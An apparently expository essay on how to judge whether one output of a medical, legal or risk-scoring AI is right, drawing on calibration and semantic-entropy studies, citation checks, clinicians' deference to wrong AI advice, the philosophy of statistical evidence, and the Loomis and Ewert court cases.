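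A high calibration error isn't always dangerous, either. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark* tested two models on diseases that cause blisters in the mouth. Claude Opus 4.7 had a calibration error of 0.251, three times Gemini Pro 3's 0.083, but the mean squared errors of their stated confidence were almost equal, at 0.104 and 0.109. This is possible only if Claude was right far more often than its stated confidence implied, so its calibration error came mostly from underconfidence.

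### Asking the same question many times

Agreement between a model's repeated answers is another possible sign of reliability, and works like a conflict ratio for a single model. In *Place Matters*, hallucinated legal citations were less common when more of a model's ten responses agreed. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) compared agreement with stated confidence on 94 multiple-choice cases, asking each model 20 times per case. They also tried a combined score, which multiplies the share of responses that chose an answer by the average confidence stated in those responses. If 12 of 20 responses choose A with an average confidence of 80%, A scores 0.6 × 80, or 48.

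The table gives the AUROC of each score, which here is the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one.

| Model | Accuracy on first try | Stated confidence | Agreement | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74% | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

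For Gemini 3 Pro, stated confidence was barely better than chance, and agreement was much more useful. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, stated confidence did slightly better. Han and colleagues favour the combined score, but with 94 cases its advantage over agreement could easily be due to chance. Even at the best figure in the table, 0.83, a wrong answer outscores a right one in about one pair in six. Agreement can also overstate accuracy on unusual cases. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* found that, on clinical problems that called for flexible reasoning, repeated answers from o1, DeepSeek-R1 and other models agreed with each other far more often than they were right.

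Counting identical answers works for multiple-choice questions, but a model can express one free-text answer in many ways. Semantic entropy solves this by comparing meanings. In the method of Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a program samples about ten answers and puts two in the same cluster if each implies the other. It then calculates

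−Σ P(Cᵢ) log P(Cᵢ)

where P(Cᵢ) is the share of answers in cluster i. The result is zero if all the answers mean the same thing, and rises as they scatter. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that ignored meaning.

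### Errors that a model repeats

Farquhar's team designed semantic entropy to catch arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next. They warn that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong. A model that learned an outdated notice period may give it in every sample, which makes the semantic entropy zero.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested detection methods on self-consistent errors, which they defined as wrong answers whose meaning was repeated in all 15 random samples. Semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is about as good as guessing or worse. This follows almost from the definition, because a self-consistent error has zero entropy, while a correct answer can't have less and often has a little more. Asking the model whether its own answer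 was true worked somewhat better on self-consistent errors, but its AUROCs were still lower on them (0.53 to 0.75) than on errors that varied (0.67 to 0.85).

The same reasoning applies to any score that depends only on how a model's answers vary. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes semantic entropy and a related self-check as functions of the model's output probabilities alone. If a model gives a true answer to one question with 99% probability and a false answer to another with 99% probability, every such function treats the two alike. Stated confidence can use other information inside the model, but the training that led it to give the wrong notice period would also tend to raise its stated confidence in that answer.

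Better models may not eliminate self-consistent errors. Tan tested two families of open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. These models are much weaker than today's best, so the trend may not have continued.

*Semantic Energy* (2025) proposes a different formula, borrowed from statistical physics, for cases where semantic entropy is low. It improved the AUROC in those cases by more than 13% on average. Tan and colleagues used a second model to help detect self-consistent errors. When one mid-sized model made such an error, a larger model from another company consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. They therefore trained a detector on the internal states of both models as they processed the answer, which raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86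 to 0.81–0.93.

The 9.6% measures something different from the 87% in the Colombian law study, which is how often models that got the same multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option. Tan's team counted all the questions on which the first model was consistently wrong, including those that the larger model answered correctly. The Colombian figure covers only shared failures, on questions with few options. A second model is most useful where it has information that the first lacks, which is less likely for a recent change in the law of a small country.

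### Passing uncertain cases to a person

Under an abstention rule, a model gives no output when its confidence is too low and passes the case to a person. A stricter rule usually lowers the error rate among the cases the model answers, but the model answers fewer cases.

Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, tested such a rule on 706 questions about medical images. They asked each question 15 times and rejected it if the semantic entropy of the answers was above 0.3. They used base-10 logarithms, so a question passes even if nine answers mean one thing and six mean another.

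| GPT-4o | Questions | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 706 | 365 | 341 | 51.7% |
| Answered | 334 | 255 | 79 | 76.3% |
| Rejected | 372 | 110 | 262 | 30% |

The filter prevented 262 wrong answers at the cost of withholding 110 right ones. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and whether a radiologist has time for the other 372 questions. For GPT-4.1, accuracy rose from 54.8% to 68.3% on the 499 questions that passed. (The paper prints 63.8%, but its results for the two sets of questions, and its stated gain of 13.5 points, both give 68.3%.)

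The 76.3% is also an average, taken over the cases that the filter selected. Most of the questions that passed were easy ones, such as what type of scan an image came from. If GPT-4o had kept its usual accuracy on each kind of question, the different mix of questions alone would have raised its overall accuracy to about 69%. That accounts for roughly 70% of the improvement.

The coverage of prediction sets is also an average. Suppose a conformal method for a yes-or-no diagnosis has exactly 90% coverage, and 300 of 1,000 patients get a set containing both labels. Those sets are always right, but in practice they are abstentions. All 100 misses are among the other 700 patients, so coverage for them is only about 86%.

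Average accuracy over the answered cases can be much higher than accuracy on the questions that matter most. GPT-4o answered 11 of the 125 questions about what was abnormal in an image and got four right. GPT-4.1 answered 31 of them and got three right. In one test of GPT-4o, all 15 answers had the same meaning and were wrong. A doctor who asked GPT-4.1 what was abnormal on a scan and received an answer that had passed the filter should have expected about a 90% chance that it was wrong.

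## What evidence can show that one output is right

A doctor can consider more than a confidence score before relying on an output. There are four kinds of evidence that a single output is right: the model's record on similar cases, proof that its testing covered this kind of case, the stability of the output, and a direct check against the facts of the case.

The AI's record is its success rate for whichever group of cases the doctor chooses. A case falls within the tested range if the test set included similar patients and equipment. An output is stable if it stays the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the random seed in training or the wording of a question. A direct check compares the output with the facts of the case, such as when a pathologist examines a tumour or a tenant reads the statute that a chatbot cited.

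| Evidence | Example for a chest X-ray that a model reads as clear | An error it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The model was right on 97% of similar scans | This scan is among the other 3% |
| Tested range | The test set included this scanner and patients of this age | The model fails on some scans well inside that range |
| Stability | Fifty retrained models all read the scan as clear | All fifty learned the same mistake |
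| Direct check | A CT scan shows no collapsed lung | The radiologist misreads the CT scan |

Evidence that a case falls within a model's tested range matters only because it shows that the model's success rate applies. If a hospital gives a child's lung scan to a model that developers tested on adults, the adult success rate doesn't apply, however high it was. If the case is within the range, the doctor can use the success rate, but being within the range doesn't raise it. A stable output gives the doctor a little more evidence, because unstable outputs are wrong more often. Only a direct check compares the output with the actual condition of the patient's lungs.

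### The blue bus and the gatecrashers

Legal philosophers have long argued over whether evidence about one case differs in kind from a success rate. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) discusses two cases in which a bus injures someone. In the first, an eyewitness who is right about 70% of the time says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company, and courts will accept her evidence. In the second, nobody saw whose bus it was, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts typically refuse to hold the company liable on that figure alone, although the probability is the same.

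People are reluctant to hold someone liable on statistics alone, even when the probability is higher. If only ten of the 1,000 people at a stadium bought tickets, and the organisers sue John, who was there, the figures make it 99% likely that he got in without paying. Most people still think it would be wrong to hold him liable on that basis. They would accept a video of him climbing the fence, even if such videos were no more reliable than the figures.

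Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, calls evidence individualized if it has a suitable causal connection with the fact at issue. In her example, a taxi makes Mrs Smith swerve into a parked car at night, and six of every ten taxis in town belong to a company whose cabs are red. If a witness says that the cab looked red, its being red would explain the testimony. If the red-cab company had given its drivers a party that turned into a drunken brawl, the party would explain the accident. If a drunk driver crashed a red cab four blocks away soon afterwards, his drunkenness would explain both crashes. The share of red cabs in town explains nothing about this accident.

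Statistics can also be individualized evidence. Thomson describes a rejected job applicant who shows that the racial makeup of the employer's workforce differs widely from that of the local population. An intention to discriminate would explain both the statistics and the rejection. Similarly, if an audit finds that one scanner's faulty detector causes a model to miss fractures, the audit's error rate is causally connected to the model's output on the next scan from that machine.

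Thomson thinks causal evidence provides a kind of guarantee, so that a jury that reaches the right verdict isn't merely lucky. She does not claim that such evidence makes a conclusion more probable. How sure people must be of having that guarantee depends on how much a mistake would harm whoever relies on them. Someone who put cold chicken in the icebox this morning can say from memory that it is there, but they should get up and look if a wrong answer would have terrible consequences.

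Enoch and colleagues use a different test, which they call sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would probably not have held it if it had been false. Suppose someone has a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning. Before they see the result, they don't know that they have lost, no matter how small the chance of winning. Someone who reads the winning numbers in a newspaper does know, even if a possible misprint leaves the same one-in-a-million chance that the ticket won. If the ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed its number, but the odds would have been the same. Likewise, if the bus had belonged to another company, the eyewitness would probably not have named Blue Bus, but Blue Bus would still own 70% of the buses.

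On both accounts, an AI output can be individual evidence about a patient. A collapsed lung changes the X-ray and the X-ray changes the output, so a model that detects the collapse resembles the eyewitness, and its success rate measures how reliable it is. A program that always outputs "no" because 99% of patients are healthy resembles the ownership figure. A model that has learned to detect chest drains falls between the two, since it may give the same output for a patient with an untreated collapsed lung as for a healthy one.

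Users can sometimes test for sensitivity themselves. A tenant could ask a chatbot the same question about two states with different notice periods. If the chatbot says "30 days" both times, the answer does not depend on either state's law.

### Whether all evidence is statistical

Many scholars reply that all evidence is statistical. Of 100 buses that the eyewitness identifies as Blue Bus buses, about 30 belong to someone else, so trusting her also means relying on a rate. Thomson quotes the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, who accepts this view, and Saks and Kidd, who go further and see no special value in individual evidence. Medical tests fit this view well. Doctors trust a biopsy because pathologists have usually been right about other biopsies, even though a needle sometimes misses the tumour.

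Interpreting direct evidence also requires a base rate. Suppose the eyewitness is right 70% of the time whatever the colour of the bus, and 30% of local buses are blue. Out of 100 buses, she would call 42 blue and be right about 21 of them, so a bus she calls blue has only a 50% chance of being blue. If 70% of local buses were blue, that chance would be about 84%.

Thomson can accept nearly all of this. She grants that confidence in a causal explanation may rest on statistics, and that an eyewitness may be less reliable than good figures. Enoch and colleagues add that a bad witness can fail their test, but ownership figures fail it even when accurate.

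They also concede the point that matters most to a patient, which is that accuracy is more important than sensitivity. They would rather their children lived under a legal system that convicts fewer innocent people than under one that convicts only on sensitive evidence. They call the opposite preference "epistemological fetishism", a charge that *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* takes up again. They argue that courts should distrust bare statistics because John has no incentive to buy a ticket if the court will find against him either way. That reason does not apply to diagnosis, because tumours don't respond to incentives.

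The statistical view is right that a 95% chance that a scan is clear justifies the same treatment whether the figure comes from a success rate or a second test. But a success rate is the same for every output in its group, so it cannot help separate right outputs from wrong ones. A sensitive check can help, because wrong outputs are more likely than right ones to fail it. The check's own error rates are still averages over other cases, so passing it makes an output more trustworthy but not certain.

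### The value of a check

Bayes' rule shows how much a check is worth. Suppose an output has a 68% chance of being right, like those for the children in the earlier worked example, and a check passes 98% of right outputs and 10% of wrong ones. Once an output has passed, the chance that it is right is

P(right | pass) = P(right) × P(pass | right) / [P(right) × P(pass | right) + P(wrong) × P(pass | wrong)]

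= 0.68 × 0.98 / (0.68 × 0.98 + 0.32 × 0.10) ≈ 0.95

If the check shares the model's mistakes and passes 70% of wrong outputs, the same calculation gives only 0.75. The table shows the results of both checks on 10,000 outputs.

| | Right outputs | Wrong outputs | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 6,800 | 3,200 | 68% |
| Pass a check that misses 10% of errors | 6,664 | 320 | 95% |
| Fail that check | 136 | 2,880 | 5% |
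| Pass a check that misses 70% of errors | 6,664 | 2,240 | 75% |
| Fail that check | 136 | 960 | 12% |

Both checks pass 98% of right outputs, so that figure can't show which check is better. The important figure is the share of wrong outputs that pass, which measures a check's sensitivity. If wrong outputs also passed 98% of the time, an output that passed would still have a 68% chance of being right.

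Measuring the share of wrong outputs that a check passes requires outputs already known to be wrong. By the rule of three, a check must catch all of about 30 such outputs to show that it passes no more than 10% of wrong outputs. A second check helps only if it catches errors that the first misses. If it also misses 10% of errors, independently of the first, it would raise the chance that an output is right from 95% after passing the first check to 99.5% after passing both.

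### Whether cited sources support the answer

Users can check a language model's answer by opening the sources it cites. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the user's situation. Displaying a citation often answers only the first question, and sometimes it doesn't reliably answer that one.

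The main study of medical answers, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), used a language model to compare statements in a model's answers with the sources cited, through a system called SourceCheckup. Even when the model could retrieve documents, valid links did not ensure that the sources fully supported an answer. The preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), reported that GPT-4 agreed with doctors 88% of the time on whether a source supported a statement. That is useful for screening thousands of answers, but about one judgment in eight would differ from the doctors'.

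*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 newer models as research agents, which search the web and write reports with citations. The 130 queries covered general subjects. A program checked whether each link worked, and a language model judged whether the page was relevant and supported the claim.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
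|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A link to a page on the right subject is little evidence that the claim is true. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims that their citations supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many pages.

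Under this strict test, a claim failed if the page did not mention it or if the judge was unsure, and a citation at the end of a passage had to support every uncited sentence before it. Many of the unsupported claims may be true. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes another evaluation, in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In a third evaluation, based on 100 tasks from real users, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

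These results vary too much to give a single rate for medical or legal answers. They also show why a failed citation check is weak evidence that an answer is wrong. In CROSSLEX, for example, the best models reached the right legal conclusion far more often than they cited the right source.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Asking another company's model is quicker than reading sources, but both models may make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the wrong options would match 33% of the time. In a second collection, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company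 shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

The pass rate for wrong answers also depends on how often the second model is wrong when the first one is. If it is wrong on half of those questions, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it will pass 30% of the first model's errors. If it also passes 98% of right answers, its agreement raises the chance that an answer is right from 68% to 87%. That is useful for a check that takes a few seconds, but far below the 95% that the better check provides.

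Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked shared errors as correct, and understated the accuracy of stronger models, because they sometimes marked right answers as wrong. Onweller's scores therefore call for some caution, although a grader that reads the cited page doesn't rely only on its training.

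Different models also tend to make similar forecasting errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between two models' errors. At that correlation, averaging three equally good forecasts would reduce the variance of the error by about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent.

Some of this correlation may not come from flaws in the models, because an unlikely event surprises every forecaster. The paper contrasts its figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from other research, so the comparison is rough.

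### How often people accept wrong advice

Hospitals usually rely on a clinician to catch a wrong output. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases. Some worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's advice as a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

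*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 voice consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. An AI assistant suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only some. In a smaller pilot study, *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, most participants were nurses.

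The table shows how often people's answers matched the AI's when the AI was wrong. The last column uses each rate in the Bayes example, with a starting probability of 68% and the assumption that reviewers agree with 98% of correct suggestions.

| Reviewers | AI suggestion | Wrong suggestions matched | Chance right after a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | Diagnosis only | 25–31% | 87–89% |
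| Radiologists | With step-by-step reasoning | 30% | 87% |
| Radiologists | Ranked list of five | 63–80% | 72–77% |
| Family doctors | Visible | 56% | 79% |
| Family doctors | Hidden | 39% | 84% |
| Mostly nurses | Visible | 50% | 81% |

Every group missed well over 10% of errors. The figures in the last column are also optimistic, because real reviewers reject more than 2% of correct suggestions. But the radiologists' rates are based on only four to seven wrong diagnoses per format, so a different set of cases might have changed them considerably.

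The row for hidden suggestions is the most informative. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong and doctors could not see it, they still reached the same diagnosis in 39% of consultations, probably because misleading cases cause the same errors in doctors and models. Much of the apparent deference to AI may therefore be shared error. The rate rose to 56% when doctors could see the wrong diagnosis, which suggests some deference as well, but the increase could be due to chance (P = 0.09). The paper's author affiliations include Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

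Training does not seem to prevent physicians from being misled by wrong AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had completed 20 hours of training in AI diagnosis, assessed six written cases. Half received ChatGPT-4o's recommendations unaltered, and half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The flawed advice lowered the average diagnostic score by 14 percentage points after adjustment. Since the advice on the other three cases contained no errors, the drop on the cases with errors was probably about twice as large. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, but about 70% of the participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

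Other models can help reviewers despite their shared errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 physicians, some saw ChatGPT-5.1's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light beside each of its recommendations. The traffic light was based on accuracy ratings from three models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. But the researchers had planted the errors in this trial too. Other models aren't especially likely to share a planted error, so the traffic light would probably be less useful for mistakes that ChatGPT makes on its own.

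*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, reports that experts were less susceptible to wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older mammography experiment in which wrong suggestions reduced accuracy from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Relying on experts can work well when the model is seldom wrong. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the model's responses. Cardiologists overseeing the model usually identified them, and together they and the model produced fewer errors overall.

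A clinician who disagrees with an AI output can also be wrong. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images before and after seeing the AI's recommendation. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. When they rejected a recommendation that differed from their first diagnosis, their final answer was right only 32% of the time.

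### A scan read as clear

Suppose a model reads a chest X-ray as showing no pneumothorax in a patient without a chest drain. Among such patients, it misses 30% of pneumothoraces and correctly clears 90% of people without one. (All the rates here are invented.) If the patient came in for an unrelated reason and belongs to a group in which 1% have the condition, the clear reading has about a 0.3% chance of being wrong. If the patient has sudden chest pain and belongs to a group in which 30% have it, the chance is 12.5%.

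For the patient with no symptoms, the model's test record is probably enough if the test set included scans from the hospital's scanner and many patients without drains. The hospital pays for that evidence once, when it tests the model, and each further scan adds almost nothing to the cost.

The patient in pain needs a direct check, because a one-in-eight chance of an untreated collapsed lung is too high. Running a second model on the same X-ray would take seconds, but models of the same design share most of their errors. A radiologist who reads the scan before seeing the model's output needs a few minutes and was trained differently from the model. But the radiologist still works from the same image, which may not show a small collapse.

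A CT scan provides new information. If it misses 2% of pneumothoraces and clears 99% of people without one, a clear result reduces the chance of a collapse from 12.5% to about 0.3%. This assumes that the CT scan doesn't tend to miss the same small collapses as the model. CT takes scanner time and uses more radiation than an X-ray, which is a good reason not to scan every patient whose X-ray looks clear.

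### A sepsis alert at a small hospital

An alert that a patient is likely to develop sepsis is a forecast. A radiologist can check today whether a lung has collapsed, but if sepsis has not begun, there is no outcome yet to compare with the alert, and staff can check only whether the patient has signs of sepsis now. Even the later outcome cannot show whether the alert was right, because one outcome cannot test a stated probability and treatment may prevent the sepsis.

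The hospital therefore needs enough evidence to justify the next step, which is usually an examination. At the four health systems that tested Epic's second model, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Suppose the small hospital expects 20% of its flagged patients to have sepsis, and an examination finds worrying signs in 80% of patients with sepsis and 20% of those without. Worrying signs would raise a flagged patient's chance of sepsis to 50%, enough to justify blood tests and perhaps treatment. If the examination found none, the chance would fall to about 6%.

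If an examination takes ten minutes and each patient triggers one alert, staff will spend 50 minutes on examinations for each patient with sepsis. Responding to repeated alerts takes much longer. At the same four health systems, staff would have had to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours, which would take between three and a half and almost six hours at ten minutes per alert.

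Before installing the model, the hospital can easily check that it records the measurements the model uses, in the same units, and that blood counts arrive early enough. Retraining the model to test its stability would take much more work and would matter mainly for patients whose scores are close to the alert threshold.

The hospital can also start its own record with few cases. If 12 of the first 60 flagged patients turn out to have sepsis, the true rate among flagged patients is probably between 12% and 32%. Reviewing 60 patients' notes at ten minutes each would take ten hours. The result would show whether the alerts are worth answering, but not which of the next 60 will be correct.

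### A tenant's deposit

Suppose a tenant who has moved out of a flat in Los Angeles asks a chatbot when the landlord must return the deposit. The chatbot answers "within 21 days" and cites a section of the California Civil Code. Published error rates for questions like this come mostly from older models, and the tenant may not find one for the chatbot's current model. Stating the city and the move-out date makes an answer for the wrong place or period less likely. Asking the question ten times is free, but it would reveal an error only if the answers differed.

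Reading the current section on the state legislature's website is also free and takes a few minutes. This is an unusually strong check because the statute itself sets the deadline, while a CT scan only indicates what is happening in the lung. The tenant could still make a mistake, such as reading an old copy or overlooking a definition in another section. Checking only that the cited section exists is not enough, as the Colombian study showed.

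It is harder to check whether the landlord may deduct the cost of repainting, because that depends on the condition of the walls, how long the tenant lived there, and what courts regard as ordinary wear. The tenant needs photographs and perhaps a lawyer.

Checking an answer of this kind takes longer, even for experts. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, evaluating and fact-checking a model's answers to medical background questions took 10 to 60 minutes per review. An hour of a lawyer's time could cost more than the landlord has withheld. By Thomson's reasoning, a tenant who only wants to send the landlord a reminder can rely on less evidence than one about to sue.

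## What courts and regulators ask for

A judge reading a defendant's risk score, like a doctor reading a sepsis alert, is making a decision about one person with a figure that describes a group. Courts in the United States and Canada have ruled on applying group figures to individual cases, and legislators have written rules about the accuracy that developers must measure and disclose. Most of these rules require an average or a figure for a group. Lawyers who file papers in court have the clearest duty to check a single output.

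### A risk score at sentencing

The leading American case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending before trial, in general and violently. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the scores, and imposed consecutive sentences with six years of confinement in total.

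Loomis argued that he had a constitutional right to a sentence based on accurate information and on his own character, and that COMPAS provided neither. The developer treats the formula as a trade secret, so Loomis could check the answers that went into his scores but not how the tool weighed them. His expert witness compared COMPAS to car insurance, which sorts drivers into risk groups, and said the judge did not know whether the comparison population came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

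The court accepted much of this but still upheld the sentence. It agreed that the scores can identify a high-risk group but not a particular high-risk individual, which is close to Imrey and Dawid's distinction between an individualized and an individual risk. For example, a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failing supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. But the court reasoned that a score helps fit the sentence to the person by giving the judge more information to weigh with everything else, and that it would raise a constitutional problem only if it determined the sentence.

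The court therefore limited how judges may use the scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must carry a written warning that covers these limits and five further points:

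- The developer has kept secret how the tool weighs its factors.
- The scores rest on group data and identify high-risk groups, not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have questioned whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study on a Wisconsin population.
- The developer designed the tool for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

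The warning contains no numbers, so a judge who reads it learns that the scores may be wrong for Wisconsin, but not in which direction or by how much. The evidence available to the court came from elsewhere and was conflicting. A New York study found the tool's accuracy satisfactory. A 2007 review for California found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there, while a 2010 study found an AUROC of 0.70, the conventional pass mark, for the general scale and a lower one for the violence scale. Even if the AUROC in Wisconsin were 0.70, a judge could not tell from that whether a "high" score there meant a 40% or an 80% risk.

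The requirement of independent reasons is also weaker than it looks, because COMPAS relies largely on criminal history. Loomis's report listed 12 earlier arrests, four new charges or arrests while on probation and at least five returns to custody while on parole. The judge had already counted that history against him, so a score based mostly on it was poor corroboration. A judge who knew the record and how often people with such records reoffend would learn nothing from a score based only on that record. COMPAS also uses other facts to a limited extent, such as drug use and criminal associates, so it adds something, but less than a separate source of evidence would.

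The sentencing judge in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* later said that the sentence would have been the same without the scores, which helped the state win the appeal. Justice Abrahamson joined the majority but wrote separately that judges who consider such tools must put meaningful reasoning on the record. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts.

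Part of the case concerned the reference class. According to the state, COMPAS compares men with men and women with women. Loomis objected to any use of gender, although both sides appeared to agree that men reoffend more often on average. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a tool that ignored gender would misclassify both sexes. Loomis cited a 1976 US Supreme Court decision that struck down different minimum ages for men and women buying beer, despite statistics on their drinking. That decision rested on the right to equal protection, which Loomis had not invoked, but it shows that using a more accurate comparison group can still be unlawful.

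### Risk tools that nobody had tested on Indigenous prisoners

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada considered a similar gap in the evidence and reached a different result. Jeffrey Ewert, an Indigenous (Métis) man who had spent more than 30 years in prison for murder and attempted murder, challenged five tools that the Correctional Service of Canada used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Their developers had built and tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people. Scores from some of the tools had influenced his security level, his requests for escorted leave and the Service's recommendations on parole.

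One of the five tools was the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide. Two people from the earlier dispute over it testified at the trial, Stephen Hart for Ewert and Marnie Rice for the government. Hart had helped to calculate the mistaken margins of error for individuals, and Rice was one of the guide's developers. Hart's argument was much stronger this time because it concerned a subgroup, whose results researchers can measure. He thought the tools probably worked differently for Indigenous people to some degree, but he could not say whether the difference was tolerable or profound because nobody had done the necessary analyses. A 2013 study suggested that one tool predicted reoffending among Indigenous offenders, but Hart discounted it, partly because the sample was small.

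The courts disagreed about who should bear the consequences of the missing research. The Federal Court of Appeal required Ewert to prove that the tools gave, or were likely to give, false results for Indigenous people, which he could not do. The Supreme Court rejected that test. A Canadian statute obliges the Service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about offenders is as accurate as possible, so Ewert only had to show that the Service had not taken those steps. The Service had known about the concern since 2000. It had studied some other tools for the same problem and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners. Similar research on these five tools was feasible, but the Service had not done it.

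The court declared that the Service had broken the statute. To keep using the tools, the Service had at least to investigate whether, and how far, they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners. Depending on the answer, it might have to modify the tools or stop using them. The court noted that errors in either direction do harm. Overestimating risk can keep a prisoner from getting parole or a place in a rehabilitation programme, while underestimating it endangers the public.

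Two of the nine judges disagreed about the statute and thought it only required the Service to keep accurate records of the scores. The government also argued that actuarial scores cannot be "accurate" or "inaccurate", and can only predict well or badly. The majority replied that, in ordinary language, a score is accurate if it matches the person's risk of reoffending. Nobody could test that for one prisoner, but the research the court called for compares groups. If 20% of released prisoners reoffended during the follow-up, that research would need the records of about 500 Indigenous prisoners to meet the rule of thumb of at least 100 who reoffended.

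Ewert also lost his constitutional claims, so the contrast with Wisconsin is smaller than it first appears. He had no evidence that the tools overestimated the risk of Indigenous prisoners, or that their results for those prisoners were unrelated to the Service's aims. He won because Parliament had already made accuracy a legal duty. Hill and Wolfe, lawyers whose organisation intervened in the case, see an advantage in this because duties in the legislation apply to everything the Service does, not only its risk tools.

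The title of *Cookie-Cutter Corrections*, Ewert's book chapter about his own case, includes the term "fallacy of division", the mistake of assuming that what is true of a whole must be true of each part. The Supreme Court's remedy addresses that mistake for one part of the prison population, Indigenous prisoners, but even after a successful study their scores would still be group figures.

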